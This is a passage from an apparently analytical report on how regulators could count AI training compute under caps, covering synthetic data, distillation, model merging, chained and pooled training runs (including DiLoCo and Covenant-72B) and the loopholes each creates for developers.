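Under their second rule, described earlier, developers report both a model-based and a hardware-based estimate, and the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product) counts as the run's compute. For the earlier example of 0.8 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, this gives 0.94 × 10^25. (An annex to the study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which gives 0.93 × 10^25.) The geometric mean treats overestimating and underestimating by a factor of two as equally large errors. It also limits what a developer gains by misreporting one figure, since halving that figure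 lowers the result by only about 29 percent.

The Commission is less strict and lets a provider use any method whose result is, in the provider's best judgment, accurate to within 30 percent. With that margin, a developer under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could report 8 × 10^23 in good faith and still have gone slightly over the limit.

The third rule spares developers from tracking small items. If a group of operations adds up to less than 20 percent of training compute, a developer can certify this instead of reporting each one, unless the regulator asks. Erben and colleagues chose 20 percent because it is slightly more than the typical error left after averaging the two estimates.

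Leaving a fifth of a run's compute untracked and out of the total would weaken a cap, because a developer could fill the whole cap with tracked training and then add a quarter as much again. A regulator could avoid this by letting developers roughly estimate the small items instead of omitting them, which would still spare them most of the paperwork of tracking those items.

### Self-play and auxiliary models

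The study first applies its rules to AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program. Its neural network suggests moves for a given position. For each move in a practice game, a search procedure explores many possible continuations, using the network to judge them, and produces a better suggestion than the network's first one. The network then trains to imitate the better suggestion, and the improved network plays the next games.

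Erben and colleagues count all the compute for this search, which far exceeds the compute for the weight updates. They include it because the search produces the examples that the network learns from, and those examples suit the network's current ability and would be much less useful to a different program. By the same reasoning, the count for reinforcement learning on a language model should include the compute for generating the model's attempts.

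Auxiliary models, which help to train another model without becoming part of it, are harder to deal with. The study's example is Tülu 405B, a version of Llama 3.1 405B that the research institute AllenAI post-trained and documented in detail. One stage used direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to prefer better answers:

1. AllenAI collected prompts and had both its own model and a pool of outside models answer them.
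2. Another capable model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored the answers, and AllenAI formed pairs of a better and a worse answer.
3. A frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, calculated how probable it found each answer.
4. The model in training made the same calculation, and the optimizer compared the two and shifted the weights towards the better answers.

Under the study's rules, the answers, scores and pairs do not count toward the training run, because another developer could reuse them. The reference model's calculations count even though AllenAI could make them in advance and store them, because they are useful only for training this particular model. The final step also counts.

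The reference model needs about 2 operations per weight per token and the training needs about 6, for a total of 8. With 405 billion weights and 150 million tokens, the stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used for the original model. It raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Under the 20 percent rule, the developer would not have to track this stage, although Erben and colleagues warn that methods that use this little compute can greatly improve particular skills, including ones that matter for safety. They would still let the regulator ask for the details.

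The distinction between generating a dataset and generating data as part of a training run is not sharp. Some of the answers came from AllenAI's own model, so they depended on its state at the time, much as AlphaGo Zero's positions did. Other developers can still make good use of the stored answers, but this is a difference of degree. A developer who generates attempts in advance could argue that they are simply a dataset. A regulator would need to specify how closely generation and training must be linked before the generation counts as part of the training run.

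Counting the compute used to train the auxiliary models would be harder still. Even if every company published its figures, nobody knows how to work out what share of GPT-4o's training compute benefited Tülu through GPT-4o's scores.

### Hard cases

**Discarded experiments.** Erben and colleagues exclude experiments and abandoned branches, which they regard as contributing to general knowledge. The Commission similarly excludes work that helps only through the lessons people learn from it. If a developer trains five candidates with 8 × 10^23 FLOP each and releases the best one, only a fifth of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP it used counts. This seems right for a per-run cap, since each candidate was still trained with only 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and picking the best is not the same as training one for five times as long. If the developer later resumes training from an abandoned checkpoint, the compute used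 to produce that checkpoint has to count, so an inspector needs to know which branches really were abandoned.

**Synthetic data.** The study and the guidelines disagree about text that models generate for use in training. The Commission counts the compute used to generate such data unless the data are publicly accessible, and it includes samples that the developer rejected. If a model produces 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues would count none of this compute when the data are reusable, though they acknowledge that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation.

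The difference can be large. Suppose a developer generates text with a model of N parameters, keeps one token in every k, and trains a model of the same size once on what it keeps. Generation takes about 2N operations per token and training about 6N, so each token in the final dataset costs

6N + 2Nk

If the developer keeps every token, total compute is a third higher than for training alone. If it keeps one token in ten, the total is more than four times as high, and if it keeps one in a hundred, the total is 34 times as high.

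Erben and colleagues object that auditors often cannot tell whether a text is synthetic, let alone which model wrote it or how many drafts someone threw away. One well-known dataset, Ultrafeedback, drew on 17 models, many from companies that do not disclose their compute. They also want to treat a company that generates its own data the same as one that buys it. These are good practical reasons, but leaving out the compute used to generate data lets developers improve a model with compute that isn't counted. The Commission closes part of this gap, but it exempts public data, so a developer could lower its total by publishing what it generated.

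In distillation, a new "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing "teacher" model. Neither set of rules counts the compute that trained the teacher, but Erben and colleagues do count the compute the teacher uses while helping the student learn. If the teacher is ten times the size of the student, its forward passes take about 20 operations per student weight for each token, while training the student takes 6. When two models improve each other during training, as in the image-generation method called generative adversarial networks, the study counts the training of both.

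Leaving the teacher model's training out of a student model's compute total avoids counting the same compute again for every student. But it also means that a large model trained before a cap took effect could pass on some of its ability to new models while adding little to their counted compute.

**Merged models.** Developers can combine the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. When the models share a starting point, Erben and colleagues would count the shared training once and add the separate training of each branch. Five branches of 2 × 10^23 FLOP each, from a base of 6 × 10^23, come to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the five models' totals would give 4 × 10^24 FLOP, because that method counts the base five times.

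The study has a different rule for models built on other existing weights, such as a mixture-of-experts model assembled from ten trained models. It counts only the compute of the largest model, on the grounds that combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25, whereas the Commission's approach would give 10^26. Erben and colleagues recognise that developers could hide compute this way, and say regulators may need to add the figures up instead if they see it happen. Their wording also covers new training that starts from an existing model's weights. Read literally, it would let a developer chain together runs of similar size while the official figure barely increased. This would defeat a cap, though it may be acceptable for a notification rule with other safeguards.

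An ensemble keeps its models separate and sends each question to one or more of them. This doesn't change any model's weights, so the study does not add the models' training compute together.

**Continual updating.** If a developer keeps training a model after release, a compute count based on its weights can only rise. A model trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and updated with 2 × 10^22 a month would reach a cap of 10^24 after ten months. The developer would then have to stop updating the model or train a replacement. Resetting the count every year would avoid this but would let compute build up without limit. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting updates that improve safety, because it is often hard to separate safety training from training that makes a model more capable.

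### Counting too little and counting too much

Erben and colleagues expect developers to adapt to whatever definition a regulator adopts, and warn that each one rewards designs that "comply technically while circumventing the spirit of compute accounting". Even a company acting in good faith will naturally prefer the method with fewer legal duties when two methods are equally good.

Even what counts as an operation can change. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with simple additions. For one such design, the study suggests that the usual multiplier of 6 in the compute formula could fall as low as 0.16, but it bases this figure on the energy the operations use, not on their number. California's wording makes clear that integer arithmetic counts, whereas the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations.

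The default is to include whatever affects the weights, which is meant to reduce the need for constant revision. Still, Erben and colleagues say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier, before reasoning models changed how developers divide their compute. A cap written into a treaty would need a body with the power to update its counting rules, or developers would move to whatever the old rules left out.

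Broad counting also has drawbacks. When a developer merges two models, abilities usually do not increase in proportion to the combined compute, so a strict sum can make the merged model look more dangerous than it is. Erben and colleagues worry that this would discourage useful research, especially on methods that need a lot of compute at first and become efficient later. Detailed records also cost money, so including minor techniques would need a strong justification.

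Counting a model's training compute cumulatively is more burdensome when the cap is a prohibition. Suppose a hospital takes an open model trained with 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP and uses another 2 × 10^22 to adapt it to medical records. Under a cumulative cap of 10^24 FLOP, that small change would be illegal. Any further training of Llama 3.1 405B would also be illegal, because the model has already passed the cap. A cumulative cap therefore needs an allowance for small modifications, such as the separate limit on post-training that Scher and colleagues propose. But a developer could use the allowance repeatedly unless the rule also adds up successive modifications.

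## Starting a run from an already trained model

Chaining works because each training step depends only on the current training state and the next batch of data. The weights already contain the results of earlier training, and the next run adds to them.

### What a checkpoint carries forward

To continue a run exactly, a developer restores the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generators. *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (2026), a study of language models trained on rented consumer chips, describes such a restart after the project's account with a hosting company ran out of money and all its machines were frozen. The run resumed "bit-exact", meaning that every number came out as it would have without the interruption. A chain that passes on the full state therefore need not lose anything compared with a single run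 of the same total compute. Meta also resumed its Llama training hundreds of times, on far larger hardware.

If a new run starts with only the weights of an earlier model, the optimizer has to rebuild its running averages, which takes a small part of a long run. Finished models are harder to continue training, because developers usually shrink the adjustments to the weights towards the end of training. To learn much from new data, the next run has to make larger adjustments again, and these can temporarily undo some of the earlier progress.

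Saving the state need not slow training much. *Check-N-Run* (2020) describes a system for content recommendation models that copies the state out of the chips' memory, then writes it to storage in the background while training continues. Saving a checkpoint every 30 minutes slowed training by less than 0.4 percent. Checkpoints are also small, given how much computation goes into them. If each weight takes one four-byte number and its running averages take two more, the checkpoint of a model with 300 billion weights is about 3.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk.

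A developer can enlarge the model between runs. In *Energy-efficient and Robust Cumulative Training with Net2Net Transformation* (2020), researchers trained small image-recognition networks and expanded them in stages. The final networks were as accurate as a full-sized one trained from scratch, after almost the same number of passes through the data. Training took fewer operations in total because the networks were smaller during the early passes. This total includes the operations from every stage, as a cumulative count would.

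### A chain under a cap of 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 300 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives

6 × (300 × 10^9) × (5.8 × 10^12) = 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

The full training would take more than ten times the compute cap, so the developer divides the tokens into eleven equal parts of about 0.53 trillion and trains on one part per run. Each run after the first starts from the previous run's final checkpoint. Each run takes about 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

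| Run | Tokens so far | Compute of this run | Cumulative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 trillion | 9.5 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.05 trillion | 9.5 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 2.1 trillion | 9.5 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| 8 | 4.2 trillion | 9.5 × 10^23 | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| 11 | 5.8 trillion | 9.5 × 10^23 | 1.04 × 10^25 |

All eleven runs comply with a cap applied to each run separately. Under a cumulative cap, the developer would have to stop about 5 percent of the way into the second run.

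The chain needs as much chip time and electricity as one long run, and its early results are poor. After the first run, the model has been trained on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter, when about 20 would be best, so a smaller model trained with the same compute would perform better. An inspector who saw the plan for that run would have good reason to ask what the developer intended to do next.

Compute structuring means splitting or altering workloads to stay below a regulatory limit. The term comes from banking, where structuring means splitting transactions to avoid reporting rules. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) consider sequential runs the simplest and most economical form, because the technical work hardly changes. Their proposals for detecting it are covered in the section on cloud records.

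### Staged training is normal

Developers train in stages for many reasons unrelated to regulation. New data may arrive, a budget may come in instalments, or one team may adapt another's model. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on adapting frontier models for "sovereign AI", describes continued pre-training followed by stages of direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Before these stages, the developers trained a separate model, Snowdon, to realign the model's values. They report the compute of each stage in the format of the European Commission's guidelines, with a separate table for Snowdon.

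Some developers already keep the records that a cumulative rule needs, although compute is harder to count in some stages than in others. The Thomson team measured chip utilisation on a smaller model and applied the results to the large one. Utilisation was 85 percent in continued pre-training, with a margin of about 1 point. In the two reinforcement learning stages it was 35 and 56 percent, with margins of 16.5 and 19 points. If those margins carry over to the large model, the compute estimate for the first reinforcement learning stage could be off by almost half. The 85 percent figure is also far above typical values for large runs, so it may measure how busy the chips were rather than the fraction of their peak speed they reached.

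Nearly all developers train in stages, so a chain of runs is not evidence that a developer meant to evade a cap. A rule that adds up the compute across the runs can be applied without proving intent.

### What a cumulative count reaches

How well cumulative counting works depends on what model a developer starts from. The easiest case is the developer's own checkpoint, because the developer knows how much compute went into it. The count is then reliable as long as the developer reports that figure honestly.

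A developer that starts from another party's open weights benefits from training compute it did not pay for. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and anyone can download it. A cumulative count includes this compute only if the rule covers compute used by other developers, and not all existing laws make clear whether they do. The new developer also depends on the original one to disclose the figure.

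Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on a finished model is also a form of chaining. Pistillo and Villalobos note that pre-training and fine-tuning use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effect. If a rule exempted fine-tuning, a developer could therefore exempt any later run in a chain by calling it fine-tuning.

In distillation no weights change hands, so a count of the compute behind the student's weights misses the teacher's training.

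| Starting point | What the new run receives | Does a cumulative count include the earlier training? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own checkpoint | Weights, usually with the optimizer's state | Yes |
| Another party's open weights | Weights | Yes, if the rule covers other developers' compute |
| Finished model, for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Weights | Yes, unless the rule exempts such training |
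| Teacher model, for distillation | Outputs only | No |

### How much fine-tuning should count

In their paper on legal loopholes, Pistillo and Villalobos discuss thresholds that trigger duties, mainly those in the EU's AI Act and the since-rescinded American executive order. In one of their examples, a developer avoids the threshold with a chain of two runs, training an existing model further on general data instead of training a better one from scratch.

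Pistillo and Villalobos do not want regulators to count all fine-tuning. It typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the original model, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. Pistillo and Villalobos would set the threshold at the smallest addition of compute that measurably improves a model's general ability.

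They calculate this from the Chinchilla study of how compute affects language models. By their reading of its data, a model's loss (its error in predicting text it has not seen) has a standard deviation of about 1 percent, so a fall of about 2 percent is unlikely to be chance. They assume that loss L falls with compute C as

L ∝ C^(−0.15)

For the loss to fall to 98 percent of its former value, compute must grow by a factor of 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144. They round this 14.4 percent increase up to 15 percent, and propose counting fine-tuning towards the threshold once its compute exceeds 15 percent of the compute that trained the original model.

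The calculation is based on pre-training and includes no fine-tuning experiments. It assumes that compute added to a finished model has the same effect as it would have had in the original run. It also seems to overstate the gain. In the Chinchilla law, compute reduces only the part of the loss above a fixed floor. For large models the floor makes up most of the loss, so 14.4 percent more compute would lower the total by much less than 2 percent.

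But targeted training can achieve a lot with very little compute. Pistillo and Villalobos show test scores for three families of models, all fine-tuned with less than 10 percent of the original compute, and conclude that the effect can be significant, particularly on narrow tasks. They also cite UL2R, a method that reportedly improved performance drastically using between 0.1 and 1 percent of the pre-training compute. The 15 percent line is a workable way to spare regulators thousands of small cases, but a model can gain important skills well below it.

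For chaining, the most important part of the proposal is that fine-tuning counts "in one instance or in the aggregate". Suppose a rule instead compared each addition only with the latest version of the model. After n additions of 15 percent, the total would be

C × 1.15^n

Seventeen additions, each just under 15 percent of the latest version's compute, multiply the original compute by more than ten, and none would count. If the threshold were a third of the latest version's compute, nine additions would be enough. Adding up all fine-tuning compute and comparing the total with the original model's compute limits the uncounted compute to 15 percent of the original, however many steps the developer takes.

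Pistillo and Villalobos expect their rule to affect only large organisations, because 15 percent of a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $15 million. That expectation does not hold under a strict cap, because at the same price per operation, 15 percent of a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $150,000, which many small companies could afford.

Pistillo and Villalobos treat model expansion, in which a developer adds new weights to a trained model, as a separate loophole. The studies they review report that it uses 20 to 76 percent less compute than training the larger model from scratch. This saving remains even if a cumulative count includes both the original training and the expansion. With a 50 percent saving, a model trained and expanded within a cap of 10^24 FLOP would match one that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP in a conventional run. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold to compensate. For a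 cap, the saving looks like ordinary algorithmic progress, which a regulator would have to deal with anyway.

### Learning from another model's outputs

Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with two methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, trained agents demonstrate a task to a new one, which may go on to surpass them. In reincarnation, a developer uses earlier agents to train a new one faster. All of these save compute, but by very different amounts:

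| Method | Reported saving |
|---|---|
| Distilled language models | 60 percent less compute for the same performance, for the best models in one study |
| Kickstarting | 9.58 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch |
| Reincarnation, to match the earlier agent | 10 to 15 times less compute |
| Reincarnation, to surpass the earlier agent | 2 to 5 times less compute |

From these and other cases, they take a factor of ten as a rough upper estimate and suggest two remedies. A regulator could cover any student whose teacher was above the threshold, or it could lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the second remedy would limit a distilled model to 10^23 FLOP.

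A single factor of ten fits this evidence poorly. Some of the other cases compare model sizes rather than training compute, and the researchers acknowledge that few of the experiments were designed to measure such savings. The saving from reincarnation also shrinks when the aim is to surpass the older model. A developer that used a few thousand examples written by another model would face the same tenfold reduction as one that trained its student entirely on a teacher's output.

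A developer might also train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that closing this gap depends on whether regulators check unreleased models. Training such a teacher would already violate a prohibition. Teachers that predate the cap are a harder problem, because using them may be legal.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, regard distillation as one of the most important gaps in compute accounting. They cite DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained partly on the outputs of its stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the compute used to train R1. They would include the compute used to train a teacher model, such as R1, whenever the same developer paid for it.

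### Counting a model's whole ancestry

The most thorough answer to both chaining and distillation is to count all the compute that contributed to a model. In an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes a method that starts from a model's output and counts every earlier computation that could have changed it. If another model produced some of the inputs, the count includes that model's training too, and so on backwards until it reaches an input that a person has significantly changed. The total therefore includes the compute used to train the base model of a fine-tuned model or the teacher of a distilled one. It excludes trial models that people chose to discard.

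In principle, this definition covers all weights and outputs, but how it applies depends on what counts as a significant change. For example, if workers lightly edit a million answers from a teacher model, it is unclear whether the compute used to train the teacher still counts toward the total.

The method also needs information that often does not exist. A file of weights shows how many parameters a model has, but not how many tokens its developer trained it on. Training a model with 70 billion parameters would have taken 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP on 1 trillion tokens and 6.3 × 10^24 on 15 trillion, so its size alone cannot show whether it exceeded a cap of 10^24. Researchers can also lose track of their own checkpoints. Some secondary experiments for *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* reused file names each time training resumed, and the researchers had to work out the lineage from step counts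 stored inside the files.

Because such records are inconsistent, Casper and colleagues would not count the compute used to train open models that a developer gets for free. They add that everyone has access to these models, so the models set a minimum level of ability that anyone can reach without effort. This exclusion is reasonable for a rule that triggers reports. Under a cap, however, it would reset the count to zero whenever someone released a model openly, and each release would raise the level from which the next developer starts.

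Casper and colleagues anticipate part of this problem and suggest still counting a developer's own open releases from, say, the six months before it began the new model. They also treat companies that formally collaborate as one developer, so partners could not split a project by publishing unfinished weights. Companies without an agreement could still build on one another's releases, whether or not they meant to exceed the cap. An exemption for open weights therefore seems too generous for a prohibition, unless it covers only models released before the prohibition began.

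If the compute used to train those older models counts in full, the larger ones can't be trained any further. If it counts as zero, a developer could add 10^24 FLOP to Llama 3.1 405B, while a developer starting from scratch would be limited to 10^24 FLOP in total. Under ancestry counting, even a student model distilled from an older model above the cap would be illegal from the start.

Many models also share ancestors, which makes double counting likely. DeepSeek built R1 from the base version of V3 and then used R1's outputs to finish V3, so adding R1's total to V3's would count the base model twice. Aguirre's definition avoids this because it describes a set of computations, in which each appears only once. But it counts all of a teacher model's training compute toward every student trained on its outputs, however little the student learned from them. Training on a thousand answers from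 a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would put any student over a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would fix this, but nobody has a sound way to work out the shares.

Many modifications to trained models are small. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes the people who modify other companies' models as numerous, spread across the world, and ranging from individuals to large corporations. These developers may lack the information about the underlying model needed to judge the risks of their changes, and the original developer cannot foresee every modification. Williams and colleagues expect that regulators will have to require original developers to reduce these risks, for example by restricting what others may change. They would regulate the modifiers directly only where modifiers could still raise risk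 to an unacceptable level.

A cap could require anyone who releases a model's weights to publish the total compute used to train it so far. The next developer would then only have to add the compute it used. This would work for new models from honest developers, but it could not establish how much compute went into older models, and somebody would have to check the published totals.

### A separate cap on further training

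A regulator can avoid much of this research into a model's past by limiting the compute a developer adds. Scher and colleagues propose a 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training for this purpose. Their draft treaty counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, so an inspector does not need to know how much compute went into the original.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a model as newly covered if a developer fine-tuned an already covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. But it apparently would not have counted fine-tuning of a model that started below its main threshold of 10^26 operations, so a chain of runs starting from such a model would have escaped the bill.

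A fixed limit is much stricter on large models than a limit set as a share of the original compute:

| Starting model | Fixed limit | 15 percent of original | One third of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 | 1.35 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^23 | 5.7 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

A proportional limit would give the largest allowances to the most capable older models. Fifteen percent of the compute used to train Llama is almost six times what the treaty would permit for a new model. Pistillo and Villalobos designed their percentage for a reporting threshold, and it would be a poor choice for a cap like this one.

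The fixed limit in the draft treaty still applies to each run. The articles that define and limit training contain no rule for adding up the compute of successive runs on the same weights, although the paper's stated aim is to restrict "total training FLOP". The treaty's effect on the eleven-run chain depends on whether the later runs count as pre-training or post-training. If they are post-training, each may use only 10^23 FLOP, and the developer would need about 95 of them after the first run instead of ten. But the treaty defines pre-training as the initial training on broad data before any specialised adaptation, so a developer could argue that all eleven runs are pre-training and that each may use up to 10^24 FLOP.

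The treaty's inspectors could stop either version, because every run above 10^22 FLOP needs their approval. To recognise a chain, they would need to know which weights a run starts from, and a later section covers how a developer could prove this. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, but Scher and colleagues estimate that a run of about that size would take about a week on the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored. Chaining a thousand of these runs to reach 10^25 FLOP would take about 20 years.

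The simplest fix is to apply the 10^23 FLOP limit to the total further training of a given set of weights, across all runs and developers. The hospital that wants to use 2 × 10^22 FLOP to adapt a model to medical records could then do so, provided earlier owners had left enough of the allowance. Older models could still become more capable under this limit. For Llama 3.1 405B, 10^23 FLOP is about 0.26 percent of the original training compute, which is within the range where UL2R reportedly made a large difference.

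## Pooling runs that proceed in parallel

Pooling combines parallel runs into one model, during training or afterwards. Eight equal runs take about as long as one if they are pooled, compared with eight times as long if they are chained. But each pooled run trains separately for at least part of that time, and the developer then has to combine what the runs learned. How well this works depends mostly on how often the runs exchange updates.

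| Form of pooling | When the runs exchange updates | Result, compared with one run of the same total compute |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | After every step | The same |
| Low-communication training | Every few dozen to few hundred steps | Close, but usually somewhat worse with many copies |
| Weight averaging | Once, at the end | Weaker |
| Separately trained experts | Once, followed by joint training | A different kind of model, with broader skills than any one expert |

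### From an exchange at every step to a single exchange

Data parallelism gives the same result, apart from rounding, as one enormous machine processing the whole batch. The 128 copies of the model that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B would ordinarily count as one run. But if the copies had been in different places, a rule that defines a run as one job on one cluster might treat them as separate runs.

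Companies may have ordinary reasons to spread a run across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites across thousands of kilometres, because finding that much electricity in one place is hard. Epoch AI expects developers to build larger single sites first. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) distinguishes this kind of project, in which one large company links its own data centres, from community projects that train a model over the internet. The two raise different problems for a cap, because a company with several data centres is still one party that a regulator can question.

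At the opposite extreme from data parallelism, developers train copies of a model separately and average their weights once, when all have finished. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a method between the two. It becomes data parallelism if the copies exchange updates after every step and use a simple optimizer, and weight averaging if they exchange only once. A regulator setting a limit on how rarely copies can communicate before they count as separate runs would therefore have to pick an arbitrary number.

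### DiLoCo step by step

DiLoCo stands for distributed low-communication training. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed it for groups of chips with only slow connections between them. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same shared weights and its own portion of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a fixed number of steps, H, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the shared weights it started with.
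4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, uses the average to update the shared weights. Every site then starts the next round from the result.

If θ stands for the shared weights, θᵢ for the weights at site i after its local steps, and k for the number of sites, the average difference is

Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ)

and the simplest outer update is

θ_new = θ − ηΔ

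where η sets the size of the update. Take a single weight that starts a round at 1.00 and ends it at 0.90, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.92 at four sites. The differences are 0.10, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.08, and their average is 0.09. With η = 1 the new shared weight is 0.91, which is just the average of the four. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also has momentum, meaning that it carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If the weight has been falling for several rounds, the update takes it below 0.91. Douillard and colleagues tried several outer optimizers, and this one worked best.

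Sites send less data if they exchange updates less often. For a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, a site sends about 200 gigabytes per exchange. Over 500 steps, it sends 100 terabytes if it exchanges after every step but 200 gigabytes if it exchanges only once, which is 500 times less. If a step takes ten seconds, its average traffic falls from 160 gigabits per second to 0.32.

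Exchanging data less often reduces the bandwidth a site needs by less than it reduces total traffic, because the traffic comes in bursts and the chips wait while it passes. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated this for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. To keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time, data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second between sites, and DiLoCo with an exchange every 300 steps needed 13. The required bandwidth fell by a factor of 24, although exchanges were 300 times less frequent. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, narrows this gap by sending the weights in fragments at different times while training continues.

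Every DiLoCo round starts from the weights that the previous round produced, so the method combines pooling with chaining. In the main 2023 experiment, eight sites trained for 128 rounds, so one model came from 1,024 separate stretches of training. Under the narrowest definition of a run, each stretch could count separately. Counting by final weights avoids this, because the 6ND rule then applies to all the tokens that the copies processed across all rounds.

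### How much a pooled run loses

The 2023 experiments used models of 60 to 400 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They remain useful because Douillard and colleagues compared pooling directly with the alternatives. They took a 150-million-parameter model that had already trained for 24,000 steps and trained it for another 64,000 in several ways. The scores below are perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

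| Method | Compute in the second stage | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight times the batch, exchange at every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight copies, exchange every 500 steps | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One copy, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than data parallelism with the same compute, while communicating 500 times less. It did worse than training one copy for eight times as many steps, which is in effect a chain. In this test, chaining runs would have produced a better model than pooling them, but would have taken longer.

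The copies could also communicate rarely without much harm. Communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. But adding copies soon brought little benefit. Going from 8 copies to 64 used eight times the compute and lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. This was probably partly due to the small size of the model rather than the method. Even a single copy saw about 300 tokens per parameter, so the model may have had little left to learn.

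Charles and colleagues, also at Google, removed that complication. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, with an exchange every 30 steps. They held the total number of tokens fixed however many copies shared the work. They used the resulting patterns to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table shows how far each model's loss was above or below that of ordinary data-parallel training.

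| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | Not reported |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and, up to 2.4 billion parameters, shrinks as the model gets larger. With four copies, it does not keep shrinking for the two largest models, perhaps because the researchers predicted those models' settings instead of searching for the best ones. A single copy trained with DiLoCo's outer update beat ordinary training at every size, so the update itself improves training, which hides part of what the copies lose by working apart.

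These percentages look negligible, but loss falls slowly as compute rises, so a small difference in loss can represent a good deal of compute. Charles and colleagues found that the loss L of ordinary training depends on model size N roughly as

L ∝ N^(−0.095)

On this curve, a model about 11 percent smaller would have a loss 1.1 percent higher. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so the smaller model would take about 20 percent less compute. Eight pooled copies at 2.4 billion parameters therefore did about as well as an ordinary run with four-fifths of their combined compute.

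Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, this penalty would mean that eight pooled runs of 9 × 10^23 FLOP each produce a model about as good as one run of 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly six times the cap. This is a large extrapolation, because the eight runs' total of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP suits a model of about 245 billion parameters, a hundred times larger than the one the penalty comes from.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a slightly more pessimistic estimate based on the same experiments, in which going from one copy to eight multiplies the compute needed by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase multiplies it by another 1.5, 10,000 copies would need about six times as much compute as one cluster for the same result, though Epoch AI calls this a naive estimate. By either estimate, the extra compute is small for a handful of pooled runs but large for thousands.

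### Covenant-72B

The largest real test is Covenant-72B, a 72.7-billion-parameter model that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That comes to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. As of May 2026, it was the largest published run based on DiLoCo.

Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips could take part, and participants could join or leave at will. In each round, a participant trained its copy of the model for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then shared its update. To keep updates small, the software sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, at very low precision, and kept the remainder to add to the next round. This made an update about 146 times smaller than a full one. The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing. In INTELLECT-1,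 an earlier training run over the internet by Prime Intellect, the chips spent about 82 percent of the time computing, even though the model was much smaller.

The connections may have been faster than Lidin and colleagues state. They give limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. By their compression figures, each participant's update would be about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second would take more than two minutes, and participants would still have to download each other's updates. The run clearly did not need data-centre links, but the paper is weak evidence about exactly how slow a connection can be.

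Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with other models trained over the internet and with two models of similar size trained on conventional clusters. In the table, 6ND gives the compute, and the average covers seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. One of these tests, MMLU, consists of exam questions with four possible answers.

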